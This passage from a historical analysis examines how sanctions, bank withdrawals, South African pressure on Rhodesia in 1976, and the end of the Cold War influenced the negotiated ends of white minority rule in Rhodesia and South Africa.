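To find out what these measures did to trade, Evenett (2002), in *The Impact of Economic Sanctions on South African Exports*, used what economists call a gravity equation. It predicts that two countries will trade more if their economies are large and less if they are far apart. With sanctions added, a simplified version is

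M = (1 − s) × (Y₁ × Y₂ / W) × B

where M is what one country imports from the other, Y₁ and Y₂ are their national incomes, W is world income, and B stands for distance and other barriers, with a lower value where these are greater. The term s is the share of the exporter's output that the sanctions shut out. If s is zero, the sanctions have no effect. If it is one third, trade falls by a third.

Evenett applied the equation to the imports of eight rich countries from South Africa and 30 other middle-income countries in each year from 1978 to 1999. This let him compare South Africa's exports with those of similar countries before, during and after the sanctions. After he excluded a few pairs of countries with unusually large or small trade, he found that the American act had the largest effect, cutting American imports from South Africa by about a third. With those pairs included, Europe's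 measures seemed to have done the most harm. American imports from South Africa did not recover after the United States lifted its sanctions in 1991.

Losing a third of its sales to one customer would reduce a country's income only slightly. If exports made up 30 per cent of South Africa's income, say, and the United States bought a tenth of them, the loss would be 1 per cent, and less if other buyers took the goods. *U.S. Sanctions on South Africa*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank that opposed the policy, reports that most producers had found new markets and that the economy got a short-term boost from making goods it had previously imported, much as Rhodesia's had. The CIA's *South Africa*, an assessment of the country's economic weak points, also allowed for an initial spurt of this kind before growth slowed.

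The oil embargo probably cost more. Hamill's *FW de Klerk's Great Leap Forward revisited (II)* cites a 1989 estimate by the Shipping Research Bureau, which tracked secret oil deliveries, that the government was paying about $2 billion a year to get round the embargo. That was roughly 2 per cent of South Africa's national income, which was then around $100 billion. In 1986 P.W. Botha told parliament that between 1973 and 1984 the country had spent R22 billion more on oil than it normally would have, and that at times it had only a week's supply left.

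### Companies that sold up

Many international companies left South Africa in the mid-1980s. Some thought business there had become too risky, and others feared for their reputation at home. Barclays Bank, the largest British investor in the country, left in 1986.

Their departure did less harm than the headlines suggested, because a company that leaves usually sells its factory to somebody else. If an American firm sells a tyre plant in Port Elizabeth worth R100 million to the local managers for R60 million, the firm loses R40 million, the managers gain it, and the same workers go on making tyres. The Heritage Foundation complained that American companies were selling to South African businessmen at "firesale prices". Such a sale does not close the plant, though over time the plant may suffer from losing its parent company's money and new designs.

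Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, examined how share prices moved when legislators or shareholders announced a boycott, or when a company said it was leaving South Africa. They found little discernible effect on the banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets. If investors had expected serious losses, prices should have dropped. Most of the companies did so little of their business in South Africa that leaving hardly affected their value.

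This is good evidence against the idea that the divestment campaign did sudden financial damage, but weaker evidence about its political effects. Share prices reflect expected profits, so they would not show whether the departure of Barclays had frightened a cabinet minister. Investors may also have expected some of the announcements. South African markets did collapse once, in the summer of 1985, after the banks stopped lending.

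### The banks and the crisis of 1985

South Africa had borrowed heavily abroad. This debt put it in more danger than foreign ownership of its factories did, because lenders could ask for their money back, while companies could not easily move a factory. The share of the debt that borrowers had to repay or renew within a year rose from 49 per cent in 1980 to 72 per cent in 1985.

Banks routinely renew such loans. Shortly after the government declared the partial state of emergency in July 1985, the American bank Chase Manhattan decided not to renew its loans or make new ones. Many people expected Botha to announce major reforms in a speech in Durban that August, but he said he would not give in to pressure. Other lenders tried to get their money out, and the currency and share prices plunged. The government closed the stock exchange and the currency market and suspended repayments on much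 of the debt.

South Africa later agreed a repayment schedule with the banks, but new lending mostly stopped. It therefore had to earn more abroad than it spent there and use the difference to pay its creditors. Whenever the economy grew quickly, imports rose and foreign currency ran short, so the government had to slow growth again. Because the population was growing faster than the economy, these slowdowns left more people without work in the townships where the revolt had begun.

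De Klerk later estimated that sanctions had lowered South Africa's annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. This was a politician's recollection rather than a calculation, and he seems to have included every kind of pressure. Over five years, a reduction of that size would have left national income about 7 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. It would not explain all of South Africa's poor economic performance, because growth had already been weak for a decade before the banks pulled out.

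The banks' withdrawal is hard to count as a success for sanctions, because bankers had good reason to leave South Africa in July 1985 even if they had no opinion about apartheid. Chase acted more than a year before the American act, when the government itself had admitted that it could not keep order by normal means. Lenders had also been nervous since Mexico's default in 1982 and had begun to prefer short loans, which they could call in quickly.

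Campaigners had nevertheless been making those loans less attractive for years. Churches, universities and American cities threatened to withdraw their business from banks that lent to South Africa, and bankers could see that official sanctions might follow. In the same month the Security Council passed a French resolution calling for voluntary sanctions, including a ban on new investment. The unrest and the campaign were also connected, because television pictures of police firing on crowds brought the campaign much of its support.

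Unrest is probably the better explanation of why the banks left, while sanctions partly explain why they did not return. If lenders had feared only riots, some should have come back, at a higher interest rate, once the emergency had quietened the townships. They mostly stayed away, and by then American law forbade most new lending. Fear of another revolt would have kept some of them away in any case.

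South Africa's leaders cared less about why the bankers had left than about what would bring them back. The government had tried restoring order by force, but that had not been enough. *Sanctions and the South African economy* (1986), a briefing from the London-based Overseas Development Institute, had argued that the government's only medium-term option was to negotiate political reform, and that the economy would keep deteriorating until it did. The economy did keep declining, but the government held out for another three years, so the briefing overstated how few options it had.

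### Whether the pressure changed the government's mind

In *Sanctions on South Africa* (1999), the economist Philip Levy thinks the sanctions of the mid-1980s probably played a very small part in ending apartheid. He points out that their economic effect was limited and that several years passed before the government gave way. He considers the collapse of the communist bloc a better explanation. He cannot rule the sanctions out, since they came before the change, but he suspects their main effect was psychological.

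Neta Crawford and Audie Klotz, who edited *How Sanctions Work* (1999), argue that sanctions can matter without imposing a large economic cost. They consider arms, oil, sport and diplomacy as well as trade and finance. An embargo may deprive a state of something it cannot easily replace, or a boycott may divide the state's supporters. Levy also allows for effects on people's minds, so his disagreement with Crawford and Klotz is over how much such effects could achieve.

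The arms embargo gives their view some support, and its military effects would not appear in any estimate of lost national income. By 1986–87, Hamill writes, South Africa's air force was struggling against Angola's Soviet-supplied fighters, and its ground troops were suffering more casualties as a result. The government began to reconsider its war in Angola soon afterwards.

There is also evidence of a split in the elite. Roelf Meyer, who became the National Party's chief negotiator, described in Conciliation Resources' *Internal and external pressure to negotiate in South Africa* how isolation led businessmen to press the government for change. The mining company Anglo American sponsored presentations that set out a "high road" of negotiation and a "low road" of confrontation ending in civil war. Meyer says they had a major impact on government audiences, including de Klerk's. In Rhodesia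 the government had used sanctions to make businesses conform. South African companies were larger and needed foreign capital, which import licences could not provide, so they had more reason and more power to complain.

Meyer also says the government felt far more pressure from political violence at home than from abroad. He was answering a question about the period after Mandela's release, so his ranking may not hold for the late 1980s. He did feel foreign pressure then, and he mentions the sports boycott as well as the economic measures, because white South Africans were "mad about sport".

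De Klerk at first said that sanctions had been irrelevant and even counterproductive, since growth and contact with the outside world would have hastened reform. Twenty years later he said that if he had not acted in February 1990, South Africa would soon have been completely isolated and its trade would have "ground to a halt". The later statement is somewhat more believable, because a president in office has good reason to deny that foreign pressure made him act. If it is true, de Klerk was reacting to sanctions he expected as well as to those already in force, and Levy's calculation leaves out this important factor. But Botha had faced much the same threat and refused to concede.

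Hamill also notes that de Klerk's speech of February 1990 closely matched the conditions that the American act had set for lifting sanctions, such as freeing political prisoners and allowing free political activity. He thinks the match is too close to be a coincidence. It is weaker evidence than he suggests, because no government could have negotiated with the ANC while banning it and imprisoning its leaders. De Klerk would have had to take most of these steps even without the act.

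Britain rewarded the speech within three weeks by lifting its ban on new investment, and the United States ended the sanctions in its act in July 1991, after South Africa had repealed the main apartheid laws. The ANC wanted sanctions to stay until the change was irreversible and asked the world to end them only in September 1993, when most had already gone. Whatever part sanctions played in bringing de Klerk to negotiate, they gave the ANC much less leverage in settling the terms of the interim constitution, which the two sides agreed on late that year.

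## The view that South Africa decided for Rhodesia

By mid-1976 nearly all of Rhodesia's trade crossed South African territory, so South Africa could have done more damage in a month than United Nations sanctions had done in ten years. Ian Smith later said he accepted majority rule because John Vorster had put "the proverbial pistol to our head".

On this view, white Rhodesians' judgement of the war and the economy mattered less than that of the South African government, which backed them but had come to see Rhodesia as a danger to South Africa. The documents support this view well for Smith's announcement of September 1976, but much less well for the 1979 settlement.

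### What Rhodesia depended on

Rhodesia was landlocked, and without Mozambique's ports it had only two railways to the sea, both through South Africa. One crossed the border at Beitbridge, and the other went through Botswana. *Henry Kissinger* (Sebenius, Burns and colleagues, 2016), a Harvard account of the American secretary of state's diplomacy in the region, lists oil, weapons, minerals and farm produce among the goods that now had to travel through South Africa.

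South African police had also helped to guard Rhodesia's northern border since 1967, and the South African air force lent crews for the helicopters that carried Rhodesian soldiers to the fighting. Rhodesia got much of its ammunition from South Africa and turned to it for money. According to the Wilson Center's *South African Government Cabinet Minutes on Rhodesia, 3 March-1 September 1976* (1976), ministers heard that Rhodesia was in an "extremely weak" economic position and wanted 20 million rand for aircraft.

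Vorster had this leverage for years but used little of it. Many members of his own party would have seen threatening Rhodesia as a betrayal of fellow whites. In March 1976 his cabinet still recorded that it would not pressure Smith's government, although it had warned the Rhodesians to assume they would fight any war alone.

### The détente of 1974 and 1975

Vorster had first tried persuasion. Portuguese rule in Mozambique and Angola had kept hostile governments away from most of South Africa's and Rhodesia's borders, but the Portuguese coup of April 1974 meant that it would soon end. Vorster came to think that a stable black government in Rhodesia would make a better neighbour than a white one permanently at war. In late 1974 he and Kaunda began their détente.

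Each man promised to get his own side to negotiate. Smith released Joshua Nkomo, Robert Mugabe and other nationalists from detention, and in December 1974 the rival movements agreed in Lusaka, Zambia's capital, to unite under Bishop Abel Muzorewa. Vorster withdrew his police from Rhodesia during 1975.

The effort soon ran into trouble. Scarnecchia (2023), in *Liberation Struggles in Southern Africa*, recounts that Smith's government rearrested the ZANU leader Ndabaningi Sithole on 4 March 1975, and that two weeks later an assassin killed Herbert Chitepo, another of the movement's leaders. In August Smith met the nationalists in a South African railway carriage halfway across the Victoria Falls bridge between Rhodesia and Zambia. Vorster and Kaunda both attended, but the talks collapsed almost at once. Vorster's encouragement had brought Smith to the meeting, but Smith did not concede majority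 rule.

### Why Vorster pressed harder in 1976

The war in Angola changed South Africa's calculations. In 1975 South Africa had sent troops there to stop a Marxist movement from taking power. The Soviet Union armed the movement, and Cuba eventually sent some 20,000 soldiers to support it. Kissinger had organised covert American help against the Marxists, but Congress banned it. South Africa withdrew in March 1976, having learned that the United States might not support it in a war against Soviet allies.

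P.W. Botha, then minister of defence, told the cabinet that South Africa could defend itself against insurgents but not against a conventional attack of the kind it had met in Angola. If a hostile government took over Rhodesia, South Africa would have a longer border to defend. "We must gain time," he said. His colleague Connie Mulder wanted to be rid of both Rhodesia and South West Africa (now Namibia), which South Africa ruled against the wishes of the United Nations. The army did not want to open a second front by fighting in Rhodesia.

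Even Rhodesian victories worried South African officials. If Smith's troops did well, Mozambique or Zambia might ask Cuba for soldiers, and South Africa would then have to choose between joining the war and letting white Rhodesia fall. Vorster therefore had a reason to want a settlement even if he thought Smith could hold out for years.

On 16 June 1976 police fired on black schoolchildren protesting in Soweto, outside Johannesburg. Revolt spread through the townships, and hundreds of people died. In *History lesson*, an extract from his book on Vorster's foreign policy, the historian Jamie Miller (2016) argues that Vorster hoped cooperation with Kissinger would win him enough Western goodwill to survive the upheaval and regain control. Miller quotes a circular from the time in which the Broederbond told its members to expect much stronger action in the townships, "depending on the development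 of foreign relations". If that was the plan, a settlement in Rhodesia was partly meant to limit the diplomatic damage from repression at home.

Vorster refused to rescue Smith three days before Soweto, so the riots there cannot have started the change, but they did make cooperation riskier for him. In September Kissinger told the British foreign secretary that he wondered whether Vorster was still strong enough at home to go through with it. White voters frightened by riots in Johannesburg might not forgive a prime minister who seemed to be handing Rhodesia to a black government.

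Michel, in *Racial Justice and the Cold War*, emphasises that the Americans stepped in because of President Ford's belief in racial equality as well as the growth of Cuban and Soviet power in the region. Kissinger could offer Vorster a meeting, which Vorster badly wanted because no American secretary of state had met South Africa's leaders for more than thirty years. By September Kissinger had also promised that the Ford administration would veto any move at the UN to treat apartheid as a threat to world peace, which could have led to compulsory sanctions.

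Scarnecchia found a British record of 5 August in which Kissinger said he had also warned Vorster that the United States would turn against South Africa if Vorster backed down. Kissinger suggested that it could discourage American investment there. South Africa's intelligence chief, Hendrik van den Bergh, told his Rhodesian counterpart that Vorster was the one having his arm twisted. Miller calls this disingenuous. It did misrepresent who was pressing Smith, but van den Bergh was right that Vorster was under pressure too.

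### Two conversations in June

Smith and Vorster met on 13 June 1976. A Rhodesian diplomat then talked to Vorster's foreign minister, Hilgard Muller, and the ministry's senior official, Brand Fourie. He reported home using the code names "Farmer" for Smith and "Friend" for Vorster. The Wilson Center's *Report on Dr. Hilgard Muller's and Brand Fourie's Reaction to 'Yesterday's meeting'* (1976) contains his account.

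The South Africans were "shattered" that Smith had not thought about his minimum terms for a settlement. Vorster had hoped to tell Kissinger what goal Rhodesia was moving towards and how many years it would take, but Smith would not be specific about the vote or a date. Vorster had politely made it clear that South Africa would not come to Rhodesia's aid, and his officials complained that Smith tended to mistake Vorster's quiet listening for agreement. The officials also told the Rhodesians not to expect much from their right-wing sympathisers in America.

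Ten days later Vorster met Kissinger in West Germany. The Wilson Center's *Conversation between Prime Minister of South Africa Balthazar Vorster and US Secretary* (1976) records him saying that the war could go on for 15 years if the Cubans and Soviets stayed out. When an American official asked whether any deal was possible with Ian Smith, Vorster answered that he could sell Smith any "reasonable deal" he could sell to his own people. If that failed, he would sell it to David Smith, the Rhodesian finance minister.

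Vorster used "reasonable" to mean that whites would have an incentive to stay and some assurance about their lives and property. Whites had already fled Angola and Mozambique in large numbers, and he did not want a third exodus. He thought Nkomo could lead a new government if outside powers guaranteed it. But he said that one man, one vote would mean dictatorship, so he was offering to get Smith to accept a settlement well short of what the guerrillas were fighting for.

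This conversation casts doubt on a common explanation of Vorster's policy, that he realised Rhodesia had no hope of winning. South African History Online's *13 August 1976* gives this as one reason for South Africa's public pledge that day to support the American effort. Vorster may have become more pessimistic over the summer, but in June he would say only that white rule would fall in "X years" and that he could not say it would be two. His fear of a wider war is enough to explain what he did.

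### The order of Kissinger's talks

British governments had always begun by negotiating with Smith, who could refuse and wait. Kissinger thought these efforts had failed because a ruling white minority had no reason to give up its position. Sebenius and his colleagues describe how Kissinger first won over the governments that Smith might have turned to for help, and approached Smith almost last.

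He originally planned to agree a common position with the "front-line" presidents, the leaders of the black-ruled states closest to the conflict, then take it to Vorster, and then impose it on Smith. By August this was failing. Britain was vague about what it would do, the presidents were backing away from their earlier support, and each used the other's hesitation to justify its own.

So Kissinger changed the order. He got a written proposal from the British at the end of August. On 4 September he met Vorster in Zurich and got a firmer promise to press Smith. In mid-September he asked the presidents whether they would support a settlement if he could get South African agreement, without telling them that he largely had it already. He feared that they would otherwise treat Vorster's concession as a starting point and ask for more. President Nyerere of Tanzania said it would be a miracle if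 Vorster got Smith to accept majority rule, but that he would then be happy to see Britain call a conference. Kissinger met Smith only after this, and planned to go back to the presidents for their final approval.

Smith found it harder to refuse because Kissinger had secured South Africa's agreement before meeting him. Otherwise Smith could have hoped that South Africa might go on supplying him, or that the United States might come to his defence against communism. By the time he sat down with Kissinger, both governments had told him to accept.

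Sebenius and his colleagues tell much of this story in Kissinger's own words, which probably makes events look tidier than they were. Miller shows that Vorster had expected to move last, after the African presidents had signed. In Zurich, Kissinger told him instead to secure "99 per cent" of Smith's agreement first. Vorster protested that South Africa could not be seen to depose Smith, and called deposing him immoral. He still agreed to persuade Smith, and told his cabinet that it would not have to remove him.

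### Pretoria, 19 September

Smith went to Pretoria in mid-September 1976, and Vorster showed him the plan. NZPA-Reuter's *Vorster exhorting Smith to yield*, which a New Zealand newspaper printed on 15 September, reports that Smith had just said in a speech that he wanted no part of "political gimmicks" such as majority rule. Nine days later, he accepted majority rule on television. The war and the economy can hardly have changed much in so short a time, so his reversal is good evidence that outside pressure produced the announcement.

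Kissinger arrived on 17 September. Vorster told him that he could probably persuade Smith, and offered to guarantee Smith's promises. On the 19th Kissinger met the Rhodesians for four hours at the American ambassador's residence. That evening they went through the details for another three hours at Vorster's official residence, where Vorster sat with them and said very little. In a private meeting, according to Miller, Vorster told Smith that South Africa would no longer support Rhodesia economically or militarily.

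Kissinger reported to Ford that Smith and Vorster both understood the "disastrous consequences" if Smith went back on his word. The United States would then have to join the international pressure on them or, at best, "let nature take its course". Kissinger also made refusal look foolish by telling the Rhodesians that his heart was heavy for them, that Ford might well lose the November election, and that a Democratic president would treat them worse.

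Smith presented the plan to his cabinet on 21 September as an ultimatum, though also as the best offer they could expect. Vorster told American television in November that South Africa had not put pressure on Rhodesia "in any way". Smith had reason to exaggerate the pressure, because he wanted white Rhodesians to believe that he had no choice, and Vorster had reason to deny it, because he wanted his own right wing to believe that he had not betrayed other whites. Smith is more credible on this point, because he used the word "ultimatum" to his colleagues at the time and because his intelligence chief, Ken Flower, also wrote that South African "arm-twisting" had finally proved too much.

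### What South Africa cut off

Newspapers and officials gave conflicting accounts of how hard Vorster had pressed Rhodesia. The NZPA-Reuter report said that he was using every means "short of economic blackmail" and had consistently refused to apply economic pressure. A few weeks later, The Harvard Crimson's *Kissinger in Southern Africa* (1976), a comment piece in a student newspaper, said he "appears to have threatened" to stop fuel and water and cut the railways. The table shows what the evidence supports for each kind of help.

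| Kind of help | What South Africa did | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Withdrew them in 1975, during the détente | Strong |
| Helicopter crews and signallers | Withdrew them at the end of August 1976 | Strong; Sebenius and colleagues give the date |
| Rail traffic and oil | Closed the border while Smith was in Pretoria | Fair; Miller reports it, but Vorster denied any boycott |
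| Arms and ammunition | Threatened to stop them, but apparently went on supplying them | Fair |
| Money | Received a request for 20 million rand for aircraft | No clear evidence of the answer |
| All economic support | Threatened to end it | Strong for the threat |

In early September the South African ambassador Pik Botha asked Kissinger to tell Nyerere that South Africa had removed "a couple of thousand" police from Rhodesia. This made South Africa sound tougher on Rhodesia than it was, since the police had left the year before. But the loss of the helicopter crews was new, and it hurt the Rhodesian army, which had to cover a large country with few men.

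Oil is the hardest case to judge. Miller says the border closure left Rhodesia with oil stocks for less than twenty days. But the file that holds the June report also contains a message in which Vorster says that "as of this moment we have not applied boycotts of any nature". The message itself is undated. In it Vorster looks ahead to a time when sanctions have ended, and the surrounding note mentions what Kissinger had said about arms supplies. Both details fit the days around the Pretoria meeting better than June.

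If so, Vorster was denying a boycott at about the time he had closed the border. His denial and the closure can be reconciled if the closure was short. South African officials could have blamed a few days' delay on congestion, because trains that used to run to Mozambique now had to go south. A stoppage of that length would not have exhausted Rhodesia's fuel reserves, but it would have shown Smith how quickly they could run out.

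The same note suggests that South Africa never stopped sending arms. A South African official explained that Vorster could not admit in front of Kissinger that he was supplying Rhodesia "and would go on doing so". South Africa withdrew some men, probably held up trade and fuel for a short time, and threatened the other measures. There is no good evidence of a long embargo. The Crimson's claim about water is hard to believe, because Rhodesia had its own rivers and dams.

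Vorster did not need to do more. Rhodesians already knew that they could not replace South African fuel or ammunition, so they believed the threat. Carrying it out with a real embargo might have brought about the white collapse and exodus that he was trying to prevent.

### Why Geneva failed

The war did not end soon after Smith's broadcast, as it should have if South Africa had decided the matter for Rhodesia. Britain convened a conference in Geneva at the end of October, but it broke up in December without an agreement.

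One reason was that the parties had not agreed to the same terms. Kissinger had promised the Rhodesians that he would support white control of the defence and police ministries during the transition, and on 22 September he sent them a text that included this provision. Two days earlier he had given Kaunda unofficial notes of the terms, and said he would disavow them if anyone published them. Nyerere had proposed an interim government with an African majority, on the model of Mozambique's, and regarded the details as open to negotiation, but Smith considered them settled because Kissinger had assured him that he would allow no new demands. The British had never committed themselves to Kissinger's terms.

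The secrecy that had helped Kissinger isolate Smith made a settlement harder. He could get each government's consent by keeping the others' positions vague, but in Geneva they all had to discuss the same text.

The more basic problem was that Vorster could put pressure on Smith but not on the guerrillas, whose bases were in countries that wanted white rule to end. Kissinger had also built his plans around Nkomo, whom he greeted in September as "Mr. President". Mugabe, who was fast gaining support among the fighters, hardly figured in them. Within a week of his broadcast, Smith complained that the front-line presidents were promoting Mugabe and warned that white confidence might collapse.

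Ford then lost the election on 2 November. Scarnecchia's chapter *We Don't Give a Damn about Rhodesia* (2023) attributes the conference's failure partly to the departure of Ford and Kissinger. Kissinger could no longer hold the process together, and Vorster lost much of his reason to help. Vorster had been pressing Smith in return for American goodwill, and the promised UN veto lasted only as long as Ford was in office. The new president, Jimmy Carter, was openly hostile to apartheid, so Vorster could expect little goodwill in return for further pressure. When Smith rejected a revised British plan in January 1977, Vorster did not force him to accept it.

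Scarnecchia also criticises how Ivor Richard, the British chairman, ran the conference. Richard began with the date of independence, which encouraged the delegations to posture, whereas Lord Carrington began with the constitution in 1979. Better chairmanship might have helped, but the guerrilla leaders would still have expected to win the war.

### South Africa and the settlement of 1979

By the spring of 1977 the two white governments were on friendlier terms. The Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Meeting of South African Prime Minister Vorster, Pik Botha* (1977) contains a Rhodesian record that describes talks in Cape Town on 31 March as "warm and fruitful". Pik Botha, by then foreign minister, told Smith that neither country could expect help from the United States, and that Ford and Kissinger would come to look like angels beside Carter.

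Botha said he had told Carter that South Africa was not committed to Muzorewa or anyone else, and would even accept Mugabe if he came to power peacefully and fairly. Later in the same conversation, Botha said that Smith could not hand over to Mugabe. South Africa still wanted a black government in Rhodesia, provided it was friendly.

Smith's internal settlement of March 1978 offered exactly that. P.W. Botha, who replaced Vorster that September, hoped to draw Rhodesia into a "constellation" of anti-communist states around South Africa. His government helped pay for Muzorewa's administration and its war. In September 1979 South African helicopters and crews took part in a Rhodesian raid on Mozambique, three years after Vorster had withdrawn such crews. By the end of the year South African troops were guarding the route north from Beitbridge.

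The main difficulty for the view that South Africa decided for Rhodesia is that white Rhodesians conceded the final terms when South Africa was giving them more military help than in 1976. Evidence of another ultimatum like the one in 1976 is also much harder to find. South Africa's refusal to rescue them therefore cannot explain both the 1976 decision and the final one in the same way.

A weaker version of the view is defensible. Muzorewa's government could not have fought on for long without South African money and fuel, so P.W. Botha could probably have prevented the Lancaster House settlement by promising to pay for the war indefinitely. Instead he let it go ahead and backed Muzorewa in the election that followed. South African leaders hoped that Muzorewa would win, or at least do well enough to keep Mugabe out, but he won only three of the 80 seats open to black voters. South Africa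 had forced a concession in 1976 that settled very little, and it allowed the 1979 settlement because it misjudged how people would vote.

### A government without a patron

White South Africa never depended on one foreign government in this way. It had its own ports and railways, a large arms industry, and coal, some of which it turned into petrol. Britain and the United States could veto or support sanctions at the UN, and their banks and companies could leave, but neither government could stop South Africa's trains. The oil embargo raised the price of its fuel but did not cut off the supply.

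Kissinger's worst threat to Vorster in 1976 was to discourage American investment, which would have slowed South Africa's economy over several years. Vorster, by contrast, could threaten Smith with a fuel cutoff that would have left Rhodesia without fuel in less than three weeks.

Foreign pressure on South Africa also came from many governments, banks and companies that disagreed with one another, so no single person could set a deadline as Vorster had for Rhodesia. P.W. Botha stayed in office for four years after the debt crisis of 1985. Whatever persuaded de Klerk to negotiate in 1990, no foreign leader could have ordered him to.

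## The view that the end of the Cold War made conceding safer

Events abroad changed the risks of negotiating for F.W. de Klerk. In the years before his February 1990 speech, the Soviet Union lost interest in African revolutions, and in late 1989 communist governments fell across Eastern Europe. On this view, white South Africa's leaders conceded when they did because majority rule no longer seemed likely to mean communist rule.

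The end of the Cold War is supposed to have made it safer to accept a settlement, whereas war, sanctions and pressure from a patron make it more harmful to refuse one. Suppose a minister in Pretoria rates possible futures from 0 to 100. Holding on to white rule is worth 50 to him. A settlement is worth 70 if it leads to an elected government that leaves white property alone, and nothing if it leads to a communist one-party state. If he puts the chance of the communist state at 40 per cent, a settlement is worth 42 (0.6 × 70), and he holds on. If he later puts the chance at 20 per cent, a settlement is worth 56, and he will negotiate even though white rule is no harder to maintain than before.

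An explanation of this kind fits Giliomee's point that de Klerk's government was unbeaten and could have lasted for years.

### The fear of a Soviet-backed ANC

P.W. Botha's government believed that South Africa faced a "total onslaught" directed from Moscow. According to the political scientist John Daniel, in *The Impact of the Cold War*, Botha and his defence officials saw the ANC as a Soviet proxy rather than a movement with aims of its own. They had some grounds for suspicion, since the ANC was allied with the South African Communist Party (SACP), several ANC leaders were also SACP members, and the Soviet Union armed the ANC's guerrillas. The ANC's Freedom Charter of 1955 also promised to transfer the mines and banks to public ownership.

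*The Impact of the End of the Cold War*, a master's thesis by du Preez (1994), describes a split within the South African government by 1986. Some officials, especially diplomats and intelligence officers, had privately concluded that apartheid had failed and that the government should negotiate. The more powerful faction, around Botha and the generals, thought rapid reform would expose the country to attack from outside and revolution within.

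Du Preez asks why the National Party acted in 1990 and not in 1986, when it already faced the township revolt, the loss of foreign loans and new sanctions. According to the thesis, these pressures were not enough to make the party act while the generals could still point to Soviet support for the ANC.

The ANC's alliance with the communists was still contentious in September 1989, when South African intelligence officers secretly met Thabo Mbeki and Jacob Zuma of the ANC in Switzerland. In *Maritz Spaarwater on the NIS meeting with Mbeki and Zuma*, Spaarwater, one of the officers, lists the alliance among the most difficult subjects they discussed.

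### The Soviet retreat

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, wanted to spend less on foreign conflicts because the Soviet economy was stagnating. He told a party congress early in 1986 that the conflict in southern Africa needed a political solution. Pik Botha, the South African foreign minister, later recalled that a Soviet deputy foreign minister had told him that year that Moscow was distancing itself from violence as a way of achieving change. In April 1989 Soviet diplomats made their first public official visit to South Africa in 33 years.

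*Post-1989 Cold War Diplomatic Shifts in Southern Africa* (Scarnecchia, 2019) uses British and American diplomatic files to trace how far the Soviet position had moved. In an article from late 1989, Vladimir Tikhomirov, a Soviet specialist on South Africa, wrote that the Soviet Union would recognise any government the majority elected and was not trying to create a socialist one-party state. But he also wrote that it was still one of the liberation movement's main arms suppliers. So when de Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC a few weeks later, he was relying partly on a forecast that Soviet help would end.

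The collapse of communism in Eastern Europe also discredited the economic system that whites feared. De Klerk told parliament in February 1990 that 1989 would be remembered as "the year in which Stalinist Communism expired", and that anyone who wanted to impose that system on South Africa should think again. An ANC government could still nationalise the mines, but it could no longer expect the Soviet bloc to support it if Western investors left. Soviet officials were telling American diplomats that they expected a new government to keep much of the capitalist economy, and one asked about joint Soviet-American mining ventures in South Africa.

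White leaders' fear of socialism did not disappear. In November 1991 de Klerk complained to an American official about Mandela's talk of nationalisation and said he would not hand the country over to "chaos or a Marxist/Socialist state". Pik Botha asked the Americans to remind the ANC that its communist allies were a liability. Both men wanted American help in the negotiations, so they had reason to sound alarmed. Still, they evidently thought the danger was worth raising nearly two years after the speech, but not serious enough to stop negotiating.

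### Barnard's case for a weaker opponent

Niël Barnard, who headed the National Intelligence Service, reasoned that Soviet money and weapons for the ANC would dwindle as the Soviet Union declined, and that "the weaker the ANC was, the more advantageous it was to negotiate with them". In public remarks quoted by the historian Chris Saunders, De Klerk similarly said that events in the East had weakened organisations that used to get strong support from there.

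Soviet weapons gave the ANC some of its leverage, so losing them might make it settle for less. But a weaker ANC would also be easier to ignore. Barnard's argument makes most sense for someone who already believed that the government would have to deal with the ANC eventually and wanted to do it at a good moment. His service believed this by the late 1980s. His argument therefore helps to explain the timing of the talks more than why the government wanted them at all.

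Daniel thinks the government misunderstood where the ANC's strength lay. He says that only the most romantic members of its armed wing ever expected to take Pretoria by force, and that its leaders accepted talks readily because they knew nobody could beat them in an election. Daniel overstates the ANC's eagerness to talk, since many members thought negotiating dishonourable until the mid-1980s. But he is right about the election, because the Soviet collapse deprived the ANC of weapons and money but hardly any votes.

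### Losing value to the West

The end of the Cold War also gave Pretoria more to lose by refusing a settlement. South African governments had long presented themselves to the West as a barrier against communism, and Western governments had sometimes protected them from sanctions partly for that reason. Once the Soviet threat had gone, Pretoria had much less to offer them. Barrell argues on South African History Online that the Western powers were no longer satisfied with Botha's limited reforms, and that the government had to go much further if it wanted them to keep protecting it from tighter sanctions.

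This also changes the minister's calculation. Holding on to white rule would now be worth less than 50 to him, so a settlement would look better even if he feared the ANC as much as ever. De Klerk later said that South Africa would have been completely isolated if he had not acted, which fits this explanation at least as well as it fits a reduced fear of communism. Because both effects came from the same events and made a settlement more attractive, it is very hard to tell how much each contributed.

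Pretoria's standing in the West had been falling for some time before 1989. When the US Congress imposed sanctions in 1986, tens of thousands of Cuban troops were still in Angola, but most legislators had decided that Pretoria's usefulness against communism did not excuse apartheid.

### Cuito Cuanavale

Those Cuban troops were defending Angola's Soviet-armed government against UNITA, a rebel movement that South Africa backed. South Africa also still ruled neighbouring Namibia, where its army was fighting SWAPO, a liberation movement whose guerrillas had bases in Angola.

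In the second half of 1987 the Angolan army attacked UNITA's territory in the south-east. South African and UNITA forces routed the army and pursued it to the small town of Cuito Cuanavale. The Angolans held on there with Cuban reinforcements, and South African attacks early in 1988 failed to dislodge them.

In *Like scorpions in a bottle*, a memorial lecture for de Klerk, Chester Crocker (2023), the American official who mediated between the two sides, says that Fidel Castro asked the Soviet leaders in November 1987 to let him take over both the war and the diplomacy. The Cuban force in Angola grew from 25,000 to 50,000, and part of it moved south towards the Namibian border. Cuba had about ten million people, so this was a larger commitment relative to population than the American one in Vietnam at its peak.

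The two sides still disagree about who won. Cuba and the ANC have celebrated the battle as a decisive defeat for apartheid, while South African generals have maintained that they achieved their aim of saving UNITA and never meant to take the town. Daniel and du Preez call the battle a setback for South Africa, and van Wyk and Möser's *1989 in South(ern) Africa* (2019) calls it a stalemate. The historian Piero Gleijeses, whom Scarnecchia quotes, argues that "Cuban military might", black militants inside South Africa and the threat of sanctions forced South Africa to settle. Crocker gives more credit to American diplomacy and to Soviet officials who had come to see the Angolan war as hopeless.

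"Stalemate" seems the best description of the campaign. South Africa clearly won the first part and failed in the second. It had lost control of the air, and sending white conscripts to fight in Angola was increasingly controversial at home, so it had no acceptable way of driving out 50,000 Cubans. But the Cubans would also have suffered heavy losses in driving the South Africans out of Namibia. Crocker compares the two armies to scorpions in a bottle, each showing it was ready to fight but neither wanting to.

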